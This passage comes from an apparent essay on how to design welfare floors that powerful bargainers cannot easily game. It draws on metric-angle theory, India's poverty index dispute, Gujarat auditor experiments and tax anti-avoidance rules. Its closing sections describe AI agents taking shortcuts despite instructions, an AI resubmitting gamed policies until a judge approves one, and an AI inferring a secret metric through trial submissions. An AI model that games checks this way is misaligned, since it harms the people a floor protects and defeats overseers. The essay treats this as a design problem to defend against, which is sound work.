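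Budde shows that if all actions are equally costly and random noise doesn't matter, someone who pays according to the metric can get a share of the best possible surplus (value minus the cost of effort) equal to the squared cosine of the angle. Rewarding litres alone achieves 36% of that surplus. Rewarding both kinds of work equally achieves 98%, even though work on the path is worth a third more than work on the pump. In this example, leaving the path out loses far more surplus than giving it the wrong weight.

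The same calculation covers gaming if one of the actions raises the measure without helping anyone. Suppose the states can add clean water or salt water. Both raise the meter reading, so y = (1, 1), but only clean water helps the villagers, so d = (1, 0). The angle between y and d is 45 degrees, and the share is one half.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used a version of this angle to compare an AI system's reward with its true goal. They optimised systems for imperfect rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees. In 19.3% of the experiments, stronger optimisation first improved performance on the true goal and then made it worse. They generated the rewards at random, so that percentage doesn't show how often a floor would fail if the parties it constrains helped choose the metric.

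### What a false gain costs

Budde warns that the angle can mislead when some actions cost more than others, because people's behaviour depends on costs as well as rewards. Suppose adding x litres of clean water costs the states x²/2, and adding x litres of salt water costs k times as much. If they must raise the reading by 10 litres, the cheapest mixture contains 10k/(k + 1) litres of clean water. They supply 9 litres of clean water when salt water costs nine times as much, 5 when the costs are equal, and only 1 when salt water costs a ninth as much, although the angle is 45 degrees in all three cases.

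Researchers can measure how hard an indicator is to manipulate. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built a phone app and paid 1,557 people in Kenya to change particular habits. Participants found it easier to change the number of texts than the number of calls, and easier to change outgoing messages and calls than incoming ones. Simple quantities, such as the average length of a call, were easier to change than complex ones, such as how much that length varied.

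They then built a scoring rule that accounted for these costs, and offered people money if the app judged them to be, for example, high earners. When people knew how the rules worked, ordinary rules performed 23% worse on average, and the new rule about 8% worse. These people were trying to raise their own scores, whereas dominant bargainers would have different and probably lower costs.

Faking a gain may take almost no effort if the bargainers control the data. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

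### How the seven bases compare

The table grades how easily powerful parties could use each tactic. An asterisk marks a grade that rests partly on a documented case or experiment, though few of these involved deliberate gaming. Grades without an asterisk rest on reasoning alone.

| Basis | Coverage | Unmeasured dimensions | Threshold | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income or resources | Medium* | High* | High* | Low |
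| Multidimensional index | Medium* | Medium* | High* | Low |
| Capabilities | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Preference satisfaction | High | Medium | High | High* |
| Self-reported wellbeing | High | Low | Medium | High* |
| Prohibitions on listed harms | Medium* | High | Medium | Low |
| Consent or veto | High | Low | High | High |

The choice of basis matters least for coverage, because bargainers can limit any measure to certain people or hours. The exposure grade is high for the three bases that need someone to state a preference, answer a question or make a decision, because somebody else has to guess the response of an animal such as a hen. An inspector can measure how much space the hen has without guessing.

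Income gets a high grade for unmeasured dimensions because a pay floor leaves out so much, as New York's delivery workers found when the apps moved the tip prompt. Its threshold is also exposed, because a small change can greatly alter how many people fall below it. According to Mint's *Poverty reduction*, the World Bank estimates that 2.6% of Indians live on less than $3 a day and 16.1% on less than $4.20. A bargainer who lowered the line from $4.20 to $3 would cut the number of people below it by about five-sixths.

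*How Many Days to Get a Dollar?* (Sterck, 2025) argues that disagreement about poverty lines gives people an incentive to choose the line that supports their story. Sterck proposes a measure with no line, the average time people need to get one dollar. By this measure, world poverty has fallen by 55% since 1990, from about half a day to five hours. A floor based on it would still need a threshold, because somebody would have to decide how many hours are too many.

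Capabilities get a medium grade for adaptation because an ability is hard to observe unless somebody uses it. If no villager has a garden, the states can claim that the villagers could all have one but don't want one. The states could also encourage the villagers to believe this.

Preference satisfaction gets a high grade for adaptation because, in the experiments, conversations with AI systems shifted people's priorities, although one of those shifts soon faded. It gets a medium grade for unmeasured dimensions on the assumption that a model infers the preferences from a list of features. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how much such a list omits, so the true grade could be higher.

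The threshold for self-reported wellbeing is harder to game than the thresholds for most other measures, because everyone can see that a floor of 5 out of 10 is lower than a floor of 6. But the bargainers can still choose which question to ask.

### Counting deprivations

*Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2016) describes the method that the most widely used multidimensional indices follow. It uses two kinds of cutoff. The first determines whether a person is deprived in each dimension, for example whether her household has a toilet. The second sets how many deprivations make her poor, usually with some counting more than others.

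The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and researchers at Oxford use the method for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index. Hindustan Times' *A richer measure of poverty* explains it as an 18-point scorecard. Four health and education indicators are worth 3 points each, and six living standards indicators are worth 1 each. A household with 6 or more points counts as poor.

The article describes a hypothetical family in Uttar Pradesh with an underweight mother (3 points), a wood stove (1), a shared latrine (1) and a thatched roof (1). Their total is 6, so they count as poor. If the government helps them build a toilet, the total falls to 5 and they no longer count as poor, though the mother is still underweight.

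A toilet is a real improvement, but a government can game the index by choosing who gets one. The index multiplies H, the share of people who are poor, by A, the average share of possible points that poor people have. Suppose four families of equal size have scores of 6, 6, 6 and 12, and the government can afford three one-point improvements.

| Use of the improvements | Scores | H | A | Index (H × A) |
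|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 6, 6, 12 | 100% | 42% | 0.42 |
| One for each family at 6 | 5, 5, 5, 12 | 25% | 67% | 0.17 |
| All three for the family at 12 | 6, 6, 6, 9 | 100% | 38% | 0.38 |

Because the index includes A, it reflects how badly off poor people are, so helping the worst-off family lowers it a little. But lifting a family at the cutoff out of poverty removes all 6 of its points, because the index doesn't count the points of families who aren't poor. A government that wants the index to fall should therefore spend the money on families at the cutoff, just as it would under a plain headcount.

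Permanyer and Riffe, in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, object that simple counting also misses how deprivations interact. For instance, lacking both clean water and a toilet may be much worse than the sum of the two deprivations.

### India's national index

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, publishes a national version of the index that keeps the ten global indicators and adds maternal health and bank accounts. NITI Aayog's *Multidimensional Poverty in India since 2005-06* (2024) reports that the share of Indians who are poor fell from 24.85% in 2015–16 to 14.96% in 2019–21. No law required the government to reach a particular score, but it had an interest in a good result and chose the indicators.

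Adding indicators to the national index reduced the weight of existing ones. Child mortality counts for 1/6 of the global index but 1/12 of the national one, where a bank account counts for 1/21, according to The Wire's *The Multidimensional Poverty Index Is Not All Encompassing*.

Suppose a household has a child out of school, which counts for 1/6, and a wood stove, no toilet, a mud floor and no bank account, which count for 1/21 each. Its score is 0.357, above the cutoff of 0.333, so everyone in it is counted as poor. If one member opens a bank account, the score falls to 0.310 and nobody is counted as poor, even if the account stays empty. The Reporters' Collective's *Modi Govt's Grand Illusion of Financial Inclusion and Poverty Reduction* describes research by the economist Suyash Rai, who notes that 35% of Indian respondents reported inactive accounts in 2021. The median for middle-income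 countries was 7%.

*To Show a Dramatic Reduction in Poverty, Modi Govt Rigged a Homemade*, an earlier investigation by The Reporters' Collective, alleges that officials picked indicators to make the government look good. It quotes an internal note that favoured a national index because governments have "complete ownership" of it. Officials also predicted, before building the index, that it would show remarkable progress. *135 million escaped poverty in five years, says NITI Aayog report* (Rajora and Saha, 2023) quotes NITI Aayog's chief executive, in the government's defence, as saying that its method is identical to UNDP's. That is true of the counting method but not of the list of indicators.

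The global index tests the allegation because it uses the same surveys without the two added indicators. Poverty fell from about 28% to 16% on the global index and from 25% to 15% on the national index. The additions therefore lowered the measured level of poverty, which would matter for a floor, but they didn't create the decline.

NITI Aayog's figures for single indicators also weaken the case against bank accounts. These are the shares of Indians deprived in four of the twelve:

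| Indicator | 2005–06 | 2015–16 | 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking fuel | 74.4% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| Sanitation | 70.9% | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Bank account | 58.1% | 9.7% | 3.7% |
| Nutrition | 57.5% | 37.6% | 31.5% |

The Reporters' Collective dates the figure of 58% without bank accounts to 2013–14, but NITI Aayog gives it for 2005–06. Most of the fall in the share without accounts came before 2015–16. Only about 6% of the population moved out of this deprivation between the last two surveys, so this change can explain much of the fall in poverty only if most of those people were close to the poverty cutoff.

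There is also little sign that the government helped only people near the cutoff. If it had, the average score of those still poor (A) would have risen, as in the second row of the four-family table. Instead, A fell from 47.1% to 44.4%. But programmes that reach everybody, such as electricity, would also reduce A, so the fall doesn't show that the poorest gained in health or schooling.

How officials defined the indicators may matter more than which ones they added. Krishnan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assumptions Matter* that the maternal health indicator asks about care during births in the past five years. In 2019–21, 75% of households had had no such birth, and all of them counted as not deprived on this indicator. The official calculation also left out people with missing data, who may be poorer than others.

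Krishnan and colleagues replaced the indicator with one for moderate or severe anaemia among women of reproductive age, and also changed the definition of housing and how people were counted. By this measure, poverty fell from 28.3% to 21.6%, and 72 million people escaped it instead of 135.5 million. When they counted only severe anaemia, the results were almost the same as the official ones. The definition of this one indicator therefore explains most of the difference.

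Their version is also open to dispute. Anaemia is a risk to mothers, but it isn't the same as poor care during pregnancy, and a government could reasonably want to measure care. A floor based on the index would be exposed to twelve choices of this kind.

The government also controls the surveys. *Anaemia, IMR, MMR, clean fuel use* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the government's latest health survey results, from May 2026, contain 101 key indicators instead of 131. The missing indicators include anaemia, child mortality, sanitation and clean cooking fuel, and the additions include household bank accounts. In The Indian Express' *Key health and population indicators, anaemia data*, ministry sources called this "data harmonisation", because other official sources already report many of the missing figures.

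That is a fair reason to avoid publishing two conflicting national figures. But the Alkire-Foster method has to count deprivations within the same household, and separate surveys can't show whether a family without a toilet has also lost a child. If the household-level data omit these questions as well, neither the government nor its critics can calculate the index as before.

### What people receive and how they respond

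Objective measures seem to resist adaptation, but they leave out parts of welfare. The count of the villagers' litres stays the same whatever the states persuade them to want, but it doesn't include their fear of the officials who run the pumps. Subjective measures take in more but are easier to influence. A question about the villagers' lives as a whole could reveal that fear, unless they are too afraid to answer honestly.

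This trade-off exists, but it isn't strict. India's index covers far more than income does, yet persuading a family to be content with a wood stove doesn't change the family's score. The extra indicators do, however, give bargainers more definitions and weights to influence.

Subjective measures also miss harms that people don't notice. People can't report arsenic they can't taste, and a blood test can reveal anaemia in a woman who says she feels fine.

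Some objective measures are also exposed to adaptation. A hen's stress hormones are an objective measure, but breeding blind hens could lower them. Adaptation can affect any metric that depends on how the protected party responds, such as ratings, choices and stress hormones, but not litres or floor space.

Even data on what people own can be misreported if they come from interviews. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report them by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. Officials who want families to look better off could press them to say that they have a working toilet. The low grades for adaptation in the table therefore assume that someone checks in person.

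### Prohibitions on listed harms

A floor could forbid certain outcomes instead of measuring welfare. For example, it could rule out any policy that kills villagers, drives them from their homes or makes them spend more time fetching water.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework can express rules of this kind. Its general constraint is γ_n · ψ ≥ c_n, where the designer chooses both the weights γ_n (gamma) and the threshold c_n. Setting γ_n equal to θ_n, person n's own preferences, puts a floor on her preference satisfaction. For the villager, the designer could instead choose weights of (0, −1) and a threshold of 0, which forbids any increase in her fetching time. The states' old policy, which gives her ten more litres and one more hour of fetching, scores −1 and fails this rule even if the states have persuaded her not to mind the walk.

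This rule resists adaptation because it doesn't use her preferences. But it doesn't cover harms that aren't on the list, so the bargainers can shift the burden to those. Since ψ is an average over all the system's decisions, the rule would also permit a much longer walk in some cases if walks were shorter in others. Prohibiting every instance would need a different kind of constraint.

Narrow definitions can weaken a prohibition without removing it from the list. The states could define driving people from their homes as eviction by force, then let the well run dry and wait for the villagers to leave. They could define killing as causing death by a direct action, which would exclude deaths that result when the system leaves a pump broken. The narrow reading of "livestock" in the US humane slaughter law left the prohibition intact but excluded almost all the animals.

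Even prohibitions often need a threshold in practice. Suppose a water system serves ten million people and exposes each to a one-in-a-million risk of death. It will kill ten people on average. A ban on any risk of death would rule out this system and probably every alternative, including leaving things as they are. The designers must therefore permit some level of risk, and the bargainers can argue for a higher one. A ban on something that is never necessary, such as torture, avoids this problem, but the designers must still define what is banned.

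### Consent, vetoes and proxies

A veto seems to avoid measurement altogether, because nobody has to list in advance what matters to the person who holds it. A villager who can refuse any deal can consider her water, how far she has to walk, how afraid she is and anything else she cares about.

However, a veto guarantees her only what she would have without a deal. If she has 30 litres a day now, she can refuse any deal that is worse for her than that. If the states cut her supply to 10 litres before they ask, she may accept 11. Lowering her disagreement point works like worsening a baseline, so the table gives consent a high grade for threshold even though there is no number to negotiate.

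The states can also influence her answer by threatening to stop repairing the pumps if she refuses, giving her misleading information, or having an AI system talk to her until she agrees. Similar methods can distort a satisfaction survey, but the stakes are higher here because a single yes can approve the whole deal.

Giving everyone a veto creates a practical problem that powerful parties can exploit. Suppose a deal is good for all thousand villagers, but each has an independent 1% chance of refusing because they misunderstand it or want to hold out for a payment. The chance that all agree is about 1 in 23,000. The states could reasonably propose a majority vote instead, but a deal could then pass with 501 votes and leave the other 499 villagers with nothing.

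Animals, infants and people not yet born cannot consent, so a proxy has to decide for them. If the states appoint the proxy and decide each year whether to renew her contract, she has a reason to agree to what they propose. A proxy from a campaign group may refuse deals that would help the animals, because a compromise would upset her donors. AI systems could decide for themselves, but their developers could train them to consent.

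Choosing a proxy who depends on neither the bargainers nor a campaign would reduce these conflicts of interest. She would still have to decide what the protected party would want, using the same incomplete evidence as a metric designer. If she overestimates how much hens value warmth and underestimates how much they value space, she may approve a warm, crowded shed in good faith, and the hens have no way to correct her.

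## Designing floors that are harder to game

No measure of welfare resists all four tactics, so a floor needs defences beyond a well-chosen metric. Most of the evidence for these defences comes from schools, pollution control and tax law. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on a bargained AI objective.

### Several metrics, each with its own minimum

Measuring more things makes it harder to move harm to something unmeasured. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) points out that if reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's result, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Even a crude measure of time spent on art would reduce the pressure to cut it.

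Designers can also make a floor harder to game by setting a minimum for each metric instead of one for the average. Suppose they score the villagers' water from 0 to 10 for quantity, purity and closeness. A supply that scores 10, 9 and 2 averages 7, so it passes a floor that requires an average of 6. If the floor instead requires at least 5 on each metric, the supply fails, and a bigger pump can no longer make up for a distant well. But separate minimums also prevent trades that some villagers might happily make, such as walking further for more water.

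Extra metrics don't help when one trick defeats them all. Manheim notes that testing students in more subjects doesn't prevent gaming if they cheat on the tests. Similarly, three meters are no safer than one if the states' officials read all three. More metrics also produce more false alarms. If each of twelve metrics has an independent 2% chance of wrongly showing a failure, a supply that meets every minimum will appear to fail more than a fifth of the time. The states could reasonably ask for a margin of error on each metric to allow for this, which would give them twelve margins to exploit.

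A minimum can also turn into a target. Manheim cites a legal limit on the hours that airline crews may work. Airlines now try to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, and crews may be more overworked than they were before anyone counted their hours. Similarly, states that used to supply water with a purity of 8 might let it fall to 5 once 5 is the official minimum.

Before adopting a metric, designers can try to game it themselves, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming". For a floor, they could ask a team of people or an AI system to find the cheapest policy that passes, then check how it would affect the villagers. If that policy is to send salt water, the floor needs a minimum for purity. This only finds tricks that the testers can think of, and the states will have more time to look for others. Manheim adds that people often do this badly, and that designers who respond by prescribing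 exact methods can stifle better ways of reaching the goal.

### Hidden and random tests

Parties can't target a metric they don't know. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. Under a published pay scheme, she concentrates on the easier one. Under an opaque scheme, she doesn't know which task will earn more, so she spreads her effort across both to reduce the risk of picking the wrong one. The opaque scheme exposes her to more risk, but in some settings it still does better than transparent ones.

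The worker responds this way because she dislikes risk. Large states and companies may mind risk much less, in which case the result depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the states save 3 by leaving salt in the water and another 3 by leaving the well far from the village. An inspector will test only one of these, and a failed test carries a penalty.

| Penalty | What the states fix if they know the test is for salt | What they fix if the inspector tosses a coin |
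|---|---|---|
| 5 | The salt | Nothing |
| 10 | The salt | Both |

With a penalty of 10, neglecting either problem saves the states 3 but brings an average penalty of 5, so they fix both. If the penalty is only 5, neglecting both problems saves them 6, which is more than the penalty, so they fix neither. Random testing therefore makes the villagers worse off if the penalty is too small.

Keeping a metric secret also works only for a while. Manheim explains that people work out a hidden metric by seeing what it rewards, and that officials may leak it if good results make them look good too. An AI system could learn it quickly by submitting trial policies, because ten pass-or-fail answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possible metrics.

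For a welfare floor, the bigger problem is accountability. The villagers can't check whether the states have met a secret metric, and officials could quietly weaken it. If the states helped negotiate the floor, they may already know the metric, in which case it would be secret only from the people the floor protects.

A better arrangement is to publish all the minimums and keep only the timing and choice of inspections unpredictable. The villagers would know exactly what the states owe them, and the states would know that inspectors might test any of the minimums. Manheim suggests a similar compromise, in which an organisation that finalises a metric after the fact announces in advance how a random draw will settle the details.

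### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Inspections are useful only if the inspectors report what they find. The best evidence is from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they choose and pay. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

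Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges returned to the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
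- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. These are the results for particulates, a form of air pollution:

| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
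|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

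Plants under the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

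However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain why the rise was so small. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had a strong reason to clean up, while those slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report.

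The experiment is strong evidence that the party under inspection should not both choose and pay the inspector. It can't isolate the effect of each part of the reform, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests this part helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could keep a higher fee and still skip the work if there were no backchecks, and a reputation for leniency would still win them clients if they weren't randomly assigned.

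For a welfare floor, the river states could pay a fixed sum into a fund before any measurement begins, and someone else could choose the inspectors and check their readings. This need not be expensive. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's total cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300. They also warn that the results might fade over time, for example if backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

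But independent inspection mainly prevents fraud, because even an honest audit of the meters wouldn't detect salt water. The pollution results also suggest that accurate readings won't raise the villagers' supply from 45 litres to 50 unless the penalty starts as soon as the supply drops below the threshold.

### Fixing the terms and revising them

Fixing coverage and the baseline before bargaining starts makes it harder for powerful parties to narrow the coverage or worsen the baseline. If the floor protects everyone in last year's census and uses last year's water supply as its baseline, the states can't improve their position by removing villagers from a list or cutting the supply. New York's taxi commission did something similar when it based drivers' pay on data from before the lockouts. This defence fails if the states anticipate the floor or get to choose which past year counts.

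Fixed terms also go out of date as children are born after the census, wells dry up and the states find new ways to game the metric. The floor needs revising, but each revision gives the states a chance to lobby for a weaker floor. Suppose the villagers lose 1 unit to gaming in the first year after a revision, 2 in the second, and so on, as the states discover more tricks. A revision stops all of these tricks, but the lobbying permanently lowers the floor by 1 unit.

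| Years between revisions | Villagers' average yearly loss over 12 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4.0 |
| No revision | 6.5 |

In this invented example, revising the floor every year is as bad as never revising it. If the states couldn't use revisions to lower the floor, yearly revision would be best, with an average loss of 1.

That suggests two separate procedures. A quick one could stop a particular trick, such as sending salt water, without reopening the threshold. A slower one could reconsider the threshold every few years. New York's law on tip prompts was the first kind of repair, though it came slowly. The states might still try to present a lower threshold as a repair, so somebody has to decide which procedure each proposal should follow.

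The states shouldn't make that decision. It could go to a panel that they neither appoint nor pay, and they could submit evidence to it like anyone else. The panel could also require stronger evidence to remove a villager from the floor's protection than to add one, since a wrongful removal may leave someone with no water.

### Giving protected parties a say

Protected parties could have power over the objective as well as the floor. Cederborg (2023) makes a proposal of this kind in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to build an AI system that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought more carefully. In the version Cederborg criticises, each person has a delegate who negotiates in a parliament like Newberry and Ord's. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery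 will settle the vote, giving even an option with few votes some chance of winning.

Cederborg argues that this gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people are fanatics who want everyone else punished as severely as possible. Each non-fanatic values their own preferred future at 1, a lesser punishment at −50 and the maximum punishment at −10,000. If nobody compromises, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about −99, to each non-fanatic. Their delegates therefore agree to vote for the lesser punishment if the fanatics do too.

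Cederborg proposes ignoring any preference about a person, say Steve, unless it counts as concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve would approve of the system taking it into account. The same rule applies to everybody in the parliament. The fanatics' wish to punish others then has no weight, so they can't use it as a threat.

In the replies to *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, one reader objected that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for a person. If the maximum punishment counted as −60, the lottery would be worth about 0.4 and the others would refuse to compromise. Cederborg answered that a powerful AI system could devise something far worse than people can imagine. Cederborg also argued that milder threats would work, because someone who wants others punished could drop the demand in exchange for extra resources, and the more hateful someone was, the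 more they would get. The second answer is stronger because it doesn't depend on extreme numbers.

Another suggestion in the replies was to forbid any outcome that includes someone who hasn't consented to being part of it. Cederborg thought this would rule out some bad outcomes but still give people no influence over which preferences about them the system adopts. In a later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that the problem is inherent in any AI system built to do what a group wants.

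The rule protects people from malice, but the dominant bargainers are more likely to be indifferent. The river states want water, and a preference about water isn't obviously a preference about the villagers. If the rule treated it as one because it affects them, nearly every preference would be about nearly everyone, and each person could block almost anything. The states could also abuse the exception for wellbeing by claiming that carrying water keeps the villagers healthy. The rule gives influence only to people in the parliament, so animals and future people would still depend on others.

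It could therefore supplement a floor but not replace one. The villagers would also need a say in the floor's terms, for instance through representatives who must agree before anyone narrows its coverage or lowers its threshold. The states can outspend the villagers, so the fund that pays for inspections could also pay for the villagers' lawyers and engineers. A secure budget would make the villagers' representatives less dependent on the states.

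### Judging by purpose after the fact

Tax authorities also deal with powerful parties who obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Many countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authority cancel the tax advantage from a contrived scheme even if the scheme breaks no specific rule. In *Introducing a General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR)* (2016), the IMF advises that such a rule should catch blatant, artificial or contrived schemes without impeding ordinary business, and notes that the difference is a matter of degree.

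The UK adopted its version in 2013. According to *Dirty dozen*, by the accountancy body ICAS, it has two steps. The first is to decide whether it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. The second is to decide whether the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax rules. This wording protects taxpayers, because an arrangement is abusive only if nobody could reasonably defend it.

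A similar test would suit the river case. If the states mend leaky pipes to save money, they might fail the first step because of their motive, but they would pass the second because the villagers get their water. Sending salt water would fail both. Borderline cases would be harder to catch. For example, DoorDash's argument that people normally tip after a service might count as a reasonable defence of moving the tip prompt, even though workers lost a lot of money.

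British law also limits the power of HMRC, the tax authority. Under the general anti-abuse rule, HMRC has to prove that an arrangement is abusive (Pinsent Masons, *The UK's general anti-abuse rule*). It can't impose a penalty under the rule without an opinion from an advisory panel (GAAR Advisory Panel, 2018). To reduce uncertainty, HMRC publishes worked examples of arrangements that might or might not count as abusive. AAT Comment describes one scheme that did count as abusive, in which taxpayers rewarded key employees with gold bullion.

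These safeguards have weaknesses. HMRC's own commissioners appoint the panel (HMRC, *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*), and Murray (2020) criticised changes that bypassed crucial safeguards in the rule's operation. A panel that judged a welfare floor would need to be independent of the states, and probably of whoever enforces the floor.

There is some evidence that these rules work. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The general anti-avoidance rule*, found that corporate tax avoidance fell significantly when countries introduced or strengthened such rules. The fall was largest among firms that had avoided the most tax, and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. A floor might likewise work better if the states had to show that an unusual policy serves its purpose. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax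 avoidance*, found that avoidance also fell among 517 Chinese firms after China introduced a rule in 2008. But China tightened and consolidated its tax law at the same time, so the rule may not explain the whole fall.

The comparison with tax has two limits. First, a company can repay tax with a penalty years later, but nobody can give the villagers back a year of clean water. Second, a tax authority usually has a government's power behind it, while a panel overseeing two states and their AI system might have no way to enforce its judgment.

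### Telling an AI system to serve the purpose

An AI system could apply a purpose test before it acts. Its designers would give it the floor's numbers and a statement of their purpose, such as "every villager should have enough safe water within easy reach", and tell it to reject any policy that meets the numbers but defeats the purpose. The system could check every policy in advance, including ones no rule-maker had imagined. Since the same system searches for cheap policies, it would have no reason to look for loopholes if it really pursued the purpose.

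Instructing an AI system not to game a welfare floor may not be enough. In the BAITBENCH experiments, telling AI agents not to use shortcuts only slightly reduced how often they did. A separate AI judge could check the system's proposals, but the system could keep submitting new ones until one passed. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each gamed policy, a system that submits a hundred of them has a 99% chance of getting at least one approved. The judge would have to limit the number of attempts and report the rejected ones to people.

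Even a system that follows its instructions perfectly needs someone to give it a purpose. Whoever trains the system can influence how it understands "enough" and "easy reach", and so gains much of the power the floor was meant to restrain. In the comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, one reader expects the people who build advanced AI to prefer a system aligned with their own goals to one aligned with everyone's. Cederborg argues there that people can't delegate the choice of a goal to an AI system, however clever. They can define the goal indirectly and let the system work out the details, but if the definition is bad, the system has no standard by which to notice.

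Whoever drafts a numerical rule has power too, but the villagers can read "50 litres" and compare it with what comes out of the tap. Under a purpose-based rule, a developer can train the system to treat 40 litres as enough without changing the text of the floor, and the villagers may never find out why they are getting less.

The purpose test could instead work in only one direction. The system could reject a policy that meets the numbers, but never approve one that misses them. A developer who corrupted its interpretation could then let salt water through, but couldn't reduce the supply below 50 litres. Somebody other than the states should choose and test the system, for the same reason that plants in Gujarat shouldn't choose their own auditors. The system should also publish its reasons, so that the villagers' representatives can challenge its decisions. If a drought made 50 litres impossible,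 the system would have to refer the matter to the panel that revises the floor, rather than waive the requirement itself.
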